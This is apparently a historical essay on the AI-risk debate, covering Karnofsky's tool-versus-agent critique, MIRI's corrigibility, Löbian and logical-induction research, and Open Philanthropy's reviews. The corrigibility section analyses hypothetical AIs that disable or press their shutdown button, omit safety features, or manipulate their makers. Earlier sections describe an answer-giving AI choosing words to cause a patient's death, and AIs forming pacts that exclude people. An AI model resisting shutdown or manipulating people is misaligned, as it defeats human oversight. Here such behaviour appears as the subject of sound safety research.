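Karnofsky thought that a kind of software he called a tool would be safer than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the user does the driving. Tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out.

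Karnofsky argued that a superhuman tool would have no motive to deceive anyone, because it wouldn't be programmed to bring about a particular outcome. He distinguished it from an "oracle", a machine with goals of its own that people confine and question. People could examine a tool's reasoning and use it to test proposed utility functions, and it might help so much that earlier theories of friendliness would become irrelevant. He believed that nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so AGI probably could too. He was greatly bothered that SIAI had published almost nothing on the idea. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which supporters often recommended to him, defined an AI from the start as a system with goals.

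Yudkowsky's detailed answer began with the calculation. He argued that Google Maps searches for routes by methods that programmers understand, but a machine that solved problems beyond human ability would have to invent its own. Researchers took about 30 years to get from the first serious results on the Rubik's Cube to a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could do better than that would have to do original computer science research and write its own code.

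Yudkowsky also thought that the display step hid most of the difficulty. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. Its designers might then require it to give explanations that people understand, so it would have to predict how they would react to each possible explanation and then choose one. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will soon die whatever he does. It has predicted that he will kill himself on reading this, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the reply true.

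This machine chooses its words for their effect on the patient, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. The example shows that "just display the answer" is an English instruction that somebody still has to turn into a program, and that an obvious way of doing so can turn the tool into something like an agent. It does not show that every tool would be dangerous. Karnofsky was right that the two steps are separate in most software. It was an open question whether they could stay separate when users no longer understood the answers, and neither man had a design to test. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one defender of SIAI declined to claim that an advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and accepted that tools might be somewhat safer.

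Yudkowsky defended SIAI's silence about tools by saying that they were only one of many supposedly obvious solutions. He noted that Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, other researchers had other favourites, and the leading AI textbook discussed the danger for three and a half pages without mentioning tools. He also said that specialists in friendliness would be needed whichever kind of machine people built, because they were the ones who could tell how much safety each design provided.

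Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what people would want. Karnofsky thought tools were the natural form of software. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone. A system administrator in the same discussion said he usually wrote a program to answer a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

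Karnofsky had foreseen that somebody might build an agent to gain power. He thought that a person that reckless would also ignore any theory of friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Muehlhauser, on the other side of the debate, made the similar point that even if six teams carefully build tools, a seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. The prediction about what people would want became testable only years later, when companies began to deploy AI agents.

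### Too many steps?

Karnofsky's third objection was that SIAI's scenario depended on more assumptions than it first appeared to. SIAI imagined a jump to a machine that beats people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would keep overtaking people in one field after another. These programs might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before computers existed. He also thought intelligence and friendliness might be hard to separate, since programmers usually judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want. He saw a more than 90% chance that SIAI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

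He did not multiply any probabilities, but a long chain of steps is weak for the same reason as the five premises of the danger argument. If five steps are independent and each has a probability of 50%, all five happen only about 3% of the time. But the steps may well not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that machine intelligence is easy to improve and hard to control, and that each step has a probability of 90% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Each step still has an overall probability of 50%, but all five happen about 30% of the time, because the same fact makes them all likely together.

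Success at the early steps can also make the later disaster less likely, if programs good enough to help build an AGI are also good enough to help make it safe. This was part of Karnofsky's point about specialised programs.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for concern did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most work, because people can copy and modify them easily, but would not necessarily do what people like. Research could improve the odds that they would, and it should start early because it might take a long time. Even without an intelligence explosion, the change could be sudden if computers became powerful enough long before anyone wrote the right software. One AI could then become ten billion as fast as people could copy it. He said SIAI did not need to guess the right design in advance, because it aimed to train experts who could judge whatever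 designs appeared.

This is a better argument for worrying about AI than the story Karnofsky had attacked, but a weaker one for funding SIAI, because many organisations could study whether machines do what people like. Karnofsky replied in the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that the more broadly SIAI defined its mission, the more impressive it would have to be to deserve the money.

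Karnofsky also listed objections that he considered weaker, such as that AGI might be far off or that an unfriendly AI might prefer to bargain with people. He observed that people are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and dislike them, but have not managed to get rid of them. He was far from calling the fear paranoid, since he wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found SIAI's case strong enough to justify investment.

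### The organisation

The rest of the review was about SIAI's competence. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he saw no evidence that SIAI's staff were unusually rational. He remarked that good essays about basketball do not show that their author can play. Staff published little research and spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. The projects they described to him in a 2011 interview included a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet (Karnofsky 2011). He was also troubled by the 2009 theft, which cost SIAI about 22% of that year's budget.

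One of Karnofsky's complaints bears on the claim of insulation. He wrote that when outsiders rejected SIAI's arguments, it often seemed to conclude that the outsiders were less rational, when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments. He also suspected that SIAI chose its staff, and the critics it listened to, from people who already shared its assumptions.

After reading a draft of the review, Muehlhauser said that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons that SIAI had never clearly explained in writing. He admitted that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He had joined SIAI only in September 2011. When he became executive director and telephoned its advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run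 the organisation, and that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

By then SIAI had consolidated its bank accounts, three or four people were checking them regularly, and it was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could eventually audit its books. In its defence, SIAI said that its board had expected to lose donations by reporting the theft but had reported it anyway, partly because it thought donors deserved honesty. Muehlhauser also said that SIAI had concentrated on building a movement because a proper research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year.

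A reader inferred from this that if SIAI had overlooked standard advice on how to run a charity, it might also have overlooked basic points when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. The inference is not conclusive, since people can be bad managers and good theorists, but it was a reasonable concern about a group that taught rationality.

The response makes the community look less like a closed sect. Karnofsky published his attack on the community's own website, where many readers praised it, and SIAI changed how it worked. Conversation notes from October 2013, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), show Muehlhauser and two colleagues handling administration and workshops while Yudkowsky prepared a list of open problems in friendly AI, as part of the institute's shift to mathematics. But SIAI gave way mostly on management. It defended its position on the danger itself, and neither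 side persuaded the other that year.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

Many supporters had told Karnofsky that SIAI deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", in which an enormous promised reward seems to justify paying for a tiny chance of getting it. Yudkowsky did not accept the supporters' argument either, and Muehlhauser insisted that SIAI's chance of success was not tiny.

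Describing how his views on AI had changed, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with most of the institute's supporters was over Pascal's mugging. That helps to explain how his views could change so much. Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities can keep that principle and still decide that AI is an important danger if he comes to think the probability is not tiny.

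Karnofsky's views also changed less than his 2012 review might suggest. In it he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising cause for donors, and advised them to save their money for better organisations rather than give up on the subject. In a later conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he said that he was interested in global catastrophic risks and saw no very sharp line between these and existential ones. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, which made a grant that year to the institute he had once advised donors not to support.

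## 2013–2018: the mathematical research and what reviewers made of it

From 2013 MIRI (formerly SIAI) made mathematics its main work. Critics had said that nobody could do useful research on the danger because there was no superintelligence to study. MIRI responded by proving theorems about hypothetical machines. Other people can check a theorem, so the papers are a fair test of whether progress was possible. But checking a theorem doesn't show whether it would help anyone build a safe machine, and most of the reviewers' doubts were about that.

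### Why MIRI studied imaginary machines

The AI programs of the time could not resist their makers' attempts to stop or change them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that people could stop a program that had a bug and change it as they liked. MIRI was worried about machines that would understand that their makers might want to change them, and experiments on existing programs could reveal little about such machines.

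Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Researchers imagined that they had a computer the size of Jupiter, tried to design a safe AI for it, and looked for obstacles they still could not overcome. With unlimited computing power, for example, anyone could write a perfect chess program by having it search every possible game, but the extra power would not help them write a program that reliably accepts correction, because nobody knew exactly what to tell it to do.

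Much of the work used formal logic, though Soares thought advanced AI systems would almost certainly not be based on it. He used logic because it was the best tool available for making exact claims about programs, such as "this program outputs 7". He also expected machine-learning researchers to work on existing systems anyway, so he thought a small institute could add more by taking up questions they were likely to neglect. According to MIRI's technical agenda, the problem of designing an agent that reliably pursues any given set of goals offered the most questions that people could already work on.

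### A machine that cannot trust its successor

Yudkowsky's self-improving AI was supposed to check each new version of itself before switching to it. He and Marcello Herreshoff ran into a problem when they tried to describe such a machine exactly. They refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another the following April, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft. An agent "tiles" if it builds a successor much like itself, which builds another, like tiles repeating across a floor.

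Suppose an operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. It acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. T could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are strong enough to describe programs and proofs. The operating system considers installing a new version that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The new version is better at finding proofs, so the old one can't predict everything it will do and has to rely on a general argument: the new version will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the new version does will be safe.

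The operating system cannot accept this argument, although most people would, because it has no proof that whatever T proves is true. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. So T can show that a proof of P would be trustworthy only when T can already prove P.

The proof assumes that T proves □P → P. It uses a self-referential sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P".

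1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves P. T can follow this argument, so it proves □L → □P.
2. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
3. This is exactly what L says, so T proves L.
4. T can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L. Together with step 2, this gives P.

Now let P be "action 57 is safe". The old version can prove "if T proves action 57 safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove that action 57 is safe. It would have to check every action of its successor in advance, which would leave little point in having a cleverer successor. It also can't rely on a general rule that T is always right. If T proved □P → P for every P, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. T could then prove anything, including that every action is safe.

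One way around this "Löbian obstacle" is to give the old version a stronger proof system than the new one. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten generations the machine uses T and can no longer approve a successor that also uses T. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this, and each new version, though meant to be an improvement, has a weaker proof system than the one before.

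An adviser who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016 thought a long enough chain would solve the problem. Soares replied that nobody planned to run such a machine. He said MIRI wanted to know why its best models of reasoning failed when a machine reasoned about itself, and a longer chain would only work around that failure without explaining it.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. Soares agreed that a machine that reasons with probabilities would probably not have this problem, since people more or less trust themselves without proving anything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong of FHI noted as early as 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such reasoners, but he did not show that they could trust their successors. The paper sketches some results of that kind. The obstacle applies to a machine that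 acts only on proofs, but the AI systems people were building did not work that way.

### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also makes some kinds of trust possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two rational players who meet only once seem bound to defect.

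The players may do better if they are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against all other programs. Two copies would then get 2 points each, and neither player could gain by switching to a different program. But Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this cooperation is very fragile. If somebody adds a comment to one copy's code, the programs no longer match and both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

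Barasz and colleagues worked on a sturdier solution at the April 2013 workshop and published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot searches for a proof in T that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

It isn't obvious whether two FairBots will cooperate, because each does so only if it can prove that the other will, and they might both defect. Suppose Anna and Ben have each written a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A mean "Anna's program cooperates", B mean "Ben's program cooperates", and P mean that both do. Anna's program cooperates exactly when T proves B, and Ben's exactly when T proves A.

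1. Suppose T proves P. Then it proves both A and B.
2. Because T proves B, Anna's program cooperates. Because T proves A, Ben's does too. So P is true.
3. T can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
5. Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The argument requires only that the programs would cooperate if there were a proof that they would. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

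As long as T proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. It defects against a program that always defects. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it an extra point.

FairBot as defined may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch dealt with this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. Researchers still used the result years later. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different cooperative programs are compatible, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through the case of two FairBots in an appendix. This is good evidence that others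 could check the mathematics and build on it.

The result is less reassuring about the danger from AI. One earlier worry was that separate AIs might make a pact that excluded people. FairBot shows how machines could keep such a pact without courts or police, by reading each other's code. People have no source code to show, so they could not join on the same terms. But the mathematics applies only to programs whose behaviour other programs can prove things about, and nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

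### A machine that lets people switch it off

*Corrigibility* deals with the danger more directly. A corrigible AI cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, although a machine that maximises a utility function normally has a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the paper with Armstrong of FHI. MIRI's October announcement of its release, *New paper* (2014), presented it as opening a new problem area in friendly AI research.

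Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious solutions. One is to make the AI uncertain about its goal, which resembles Yudkowsky's design of 2001. They imagined an AI that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction and whose makers expect to be able to complain if it does something alarming. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right thing to maximise.

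The other rejected solution is to penalise deception. The AI would then have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of "deception" does not cover. Soares and colleagues compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

They reduced the problem to a machine with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that combines the AI's normal goal with a reward for shutting down, and set five conditions:

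1. The AI has a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build helpers and successors only insofar as they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest attempt rewards the AI for normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. If shutting down is worth 20 points, leaving the button alone gives the AI an expected score of 60. Disabling the button would lose it 10 points' worth of work but leave it with 90, so it disables the button. If shutting down is worth 200 points, leaving the button alone gives an expected score of 150, while pressing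 it gives 200, so the AI presses it. If it couldn't reach the button, it might frighten people into pressing it. Giving 100 points in both cases solves this at first, but the amounts stop matching as soon as the AI's prospects change.

Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment automatically. Let N be the score for normal work and S the score for shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the AI receives S + f, where

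f = E(N | not pressed) − E(S | pressed)

and E is the average the AI expects, given its first action. With this correction the AI always expects the same total whether or not anybody presses the button. It won't give up even a tiny amount of normal work to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when told to, because f is already fixed by then and shutting down gives the highest S. The technique therefore meets the first condition, and in a sense the fifth.

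It fails the fourth. In the paper's example, the AI is running a construction project and writing the software for heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machinery to a safe stop when somebody presses the button. Suppose this takes one point's worth of work out of 100, and machinery that keeps running after a shutdown would lower S by 1,000:

| | N if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | Correction f | Total if somebody presses |
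|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery stops safely | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machinery keeps running | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The AI expects 100 points if it omits the safety feature and 99 if it includes it, so it omits the feature. The correction compensates the AI for any harm a shutdown would cause, so the AI has no reason to prevent that harm.

The second and third conditions fail in another example. The AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E(N | not pressed) would be 10. The correction would therefore give the AI 10 points on average even when the arm pressed the button. The AI therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third condition. By the same reasoning, it would remove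 an arm that pressed the button after heads, which breaks the second. If the AI expected its makers to switch it off after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change them so that they would not.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about fixing the problem with the machinery, because compensating the AI is central to how utility indifference works. They also doubted that a safe shutdown would be easy to define. An AI that stopped partway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work could mean staying on for days. They left the problem "wide-open".

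In an email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky conceded that Armstrong's original proposal had "completely failed to work". A critic may object that a failed solution to a toy problem is not much progress. Yudkowsky still thought it was a great improvement on joking that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch, because researchers could now see exactly what remained unsolved.

This work also gave later researchers specific claims to dispute. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI that wants to be shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it found a way to escape human control. Soares and colleagues had raised the risk that such an AI might manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button, but the paper argues that this risk is not so serious.

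### Prices for unproved statements

Nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. Mathematics determines the answer, so standard probability theory gives the claim a probability of either 0 or 1. A sensible person, though, would say about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory of this kind of uncertainty, which comes from not having done a calculation. A machine that reasons about other programs, or about its own future calculations, would face it constantly.

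By April 2016 MIRI had two partial answers. *Inductive Coherence* presented a method that respected logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* presented one that learned statistical patterns, such as the frequency of digits. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflicted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a method that did both.

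*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the market sets prices, a separate process publishes newly proved theorems, and programs called traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices satisfy the "logical induction criterion" if no efficient trader can do this. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as its cube.

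Suppose the market keeps pricing claims of the form "this distant digit of π is 7" at 20 cents. A trader sells one share in each of 1,000 such claims and takes in $200. If a tenth of the digits are 7, it pays out $100 and keeps $100. There are always more digits, so it could make unlimited profits unless the market lowered the price. The price must eventually settle near 10 cents, provided no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits. Now suppose "the digit is 7" costs 10 cents and "the digit is not 7" costs 80. Another trader can buy both for 90 cents and receive $1 whichever is true. The market can stop this only by moving the two prices until they add up to about $1.

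Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. Such a program learns to predict many patterns long before it has the resources to work out the answers. It also learns to estimate its own current beliefs accurately, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

The criterion applies only to the long run. A trader that makes a million dollars and then stops making money has not exploited the market, so the prices can be nonsense for any limited period. A real machine has to act at some point, and the criterion does not guarantee that its prices will be good by then.

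### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge, so before making its first grant it asked for five of the institute's best results from the previous 18 months. It wanted work by newer staff, partly to see what an additional researcher might contribute. The five included logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published, but not the papers on FairBot, corrigibility or the original Löbian obstacle. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part in the review.

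Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016). The most favorable was of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had written working software for the kind of chain in which each system can verify a slightly weaker one. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. But nobody had yet tried the software on a program that actually updates itself.

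*Inductive Coherence* received less favorable reviews. One professor thought its theorems seemed correct but not particularly interesting. The method's running time was double-exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. He also suspected that nobody could tell how close the method's current estimate was to its final one.

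One of Open Philanthropy's advisers made a more important objection to the same paper. The adviser argued that a system can miss some patterns and still be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is, and that even a system that reasons perfectly in the long run can be dangerous when it has limited time. The objection applies to logical induction too. Reasoning well makes a machine more capable, but it makes the machine safer only if people can use the theory of that reasoning to understand or control what the machine does.

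*Asymptotic Convergence* received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs and could not confirm the main result, though he suspected the gaps could be fixed with considerable effort. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications of two of the disputed steps.

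These reviews count against the claim that no research was possible. Experts read the papers, understood most of the arguments and found specific mistakes, and MIRI responded to them, which is how other fields check progress.

Reviewers were much less favourable about the amount of progress. Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" and compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, although the five results were only a sample of its work.

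Open Philanthropy had also asked Soares to predict the verdicts. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good outside review, Fallenstein and Kumar's paper 10%, and *Asymptotic Convergence* 8%. He was right to expect little enthusiasm, but Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did far better than he predicted. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anybody called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, and one reviewer came close to that.

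MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, poor reviews are hardly evidence at all, since they are about equally likely either way. Critics could reasonably see this as MIRI explaining away bad news before it arrived. But Soares's later conduct is evidence against this reading. He published his predictions, including the poor ones, and agreed with much of the criticism. He called the review that mentioned the graduate student "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He also accepted that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling by itself, and said they were valuable for what they had led to.

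The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the danger. They strongly agreed that this work was especially unlikely to help if somebody built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Companies later built their leading systems with deep learning.

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made a grant at all partly because it did not fully trust its own judgement. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to support an unusual approach, recognise MIRI's early work in describing the problem, and compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review.

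This partly supports the critics' claim about organisations. A funder that believed in the danger gave half a million dollars to research it did not think very useful. But the funder remained critical even though it shared MIRI's fear. It paid experts to look for weaknesses, published what they found and gave much less than it might have.

### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's reply

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his own view of MIRI's theoretical work. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, and had fallen back on a simple one. The argument was that if people don't understand how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic. Basic science might provide that understanding, as it had in physics and computing.

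Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could explain what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's theories would provide the explanation. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a theory of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, a much smaller benefit than MIRI hoped for.

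He also suspected that the theories would lose their attractive properties once somebody simplified them enough to run on a real computer. It may be possible in principle to describe a neural network as a rough version of an ideal reasoner, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or why it fails.

Dewey worried that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. He knew that judging the work by this could be unfair to MIRI, because few philosophers had taken up its work on decision theory either, and he considered that a significant advance in philosophy. But researchers had shown much more interest in some of MIRI's other subjects, including corrigibility. Stuart Russell had made the problem of giving machines the right values a central theme of his work, and students and researchers at his centre were publishing on error-tolerance. So Dewey did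 not think MIRI's position outside the universities fully explained the lack of interest in its theories of reasoning.

He thought a mature version of these theories had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10% chance once he took other approaches into account. Drawing largely on Christiano's writing, he preferred training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano argued that such an AI would need only a vague understanding of people to know that they do not want to be killed. If it started out roughly right, it would ask people what they wanted and avoid manipulating them, and so gradually improve. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view that leaving out one part of human values could ruin the future.

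Soares answered that he didn't expect an AGI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. If a careful team failed, he thought, it would most likely be because it couldn't build an AGI at all, or because it saw that its AI had the wrong goals but didn't know how to correct them in time. He wanted to avoid early design decisions that seem minor but make later correction very hard. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice, made in the early 1970s, was still a major source of security holes decades later.

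He thought AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used. He gave Claude Shannon's work on information, Turing's on computation and Thomas Bayes's on probability as better examples of useful basic theory.

Dewey asked which failures the research would help to prevent. MIRI's side listed several in reply, such as a machine whose goal matches what people want while it is weak but not once it becomes more capable. They added that a single research problem usually had no simple connection to a single kind of failure. MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many kinds of failure at once.

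That may well be how basic science works, but it makes success hard to recognise. If a theory is not meant to prevent any particular failure, nobody can test it by checking whether a failure still happens. The example of C supports Dewey's argument as much as Soares's, because programmers learned how much the decision mattered from attacks on real programs. Turing is a better precedent for MIRI, because he worked out basic limits on what computers can do before anyone had built a modern one.

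Another participant in the discussion suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. He thought MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. This is a fair warning about comparing an old idea with a new one, but it is no reason to expect MIRI's theories to apply to real systems.

Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to expand its theoretical work. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The main change was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and considered outstanding by others in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research.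 It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, and one expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a theory will be useful. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions, and said only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. Outsiders had little opportunity to test that judgement on newer work, because MIRI soon stopped publishing most of its research.

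## 2014–2018: public attention and the charge of paranoia

While MIRI worked on its theorems, newspapers began to cover the danger from AI. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote in the British newspaper the Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

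Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI thought that Hawking's and Musk's often-repeated comments drew heavily on Bostrom's book. If so, the comments publicized his argument but added little independent evidence for it.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 was much milder. Its signatories called it timely to direct research at more than making AI more capable, in a passage reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*. Yampolskiy cites this letter and several others as proof of a broad consensus that AI risks deserve resources. The letters may well show that, but a researcher could sign the 2015 letter without believing that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

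Musk also gave the institute $10 million for research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each, so his gift could have funded both for about five years.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known argument that the fear was out of proportion. In an interview reproduced in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he explained that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, or perhaps thousands in the case of AI, but he did not know how anyone could work on them productively now. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he had no objection to committees on the subject but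 did not want to be on one. (He had been on one in 2009, the AI researchers' panel at Asilomar.)

The comparison depends on the danger growing slowly and visibly. Mars would have a first settlement, a first city and a first housing shortage before it became overpopulated, and each would give people time to react. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought AI might become dangerous without such warnings. Ng's comparison should persuade someone who expects a gradual takeoff, but it gives no reason to expect one.

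Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He gave his best reason in a 2017 essay on bad predictions. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, others rightly assume that the person knows what shape a frisbee is and whether it is edible. A program in 2017 might produce the same caption without having either piece of knowledge, so people who judged it as they would judge a person badly overestimated it. This was a good reason to discount impressive demonstrations, but a much weaker reason to think that general AI was centuries away, because a program's limitations in one year are little evidence of how fast later programs will improve.

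Steven Pinker objected to the idea that clever machines would want power. In a comment quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and said the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". This is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. MIRI replied that it feared AIs would wipe people out because this was the most effective way to achieve almost any goal, not because they would want to. That answers the charge about alpha males, but "almost any" is a strong claim that depends on the argument about self-protection and resources.

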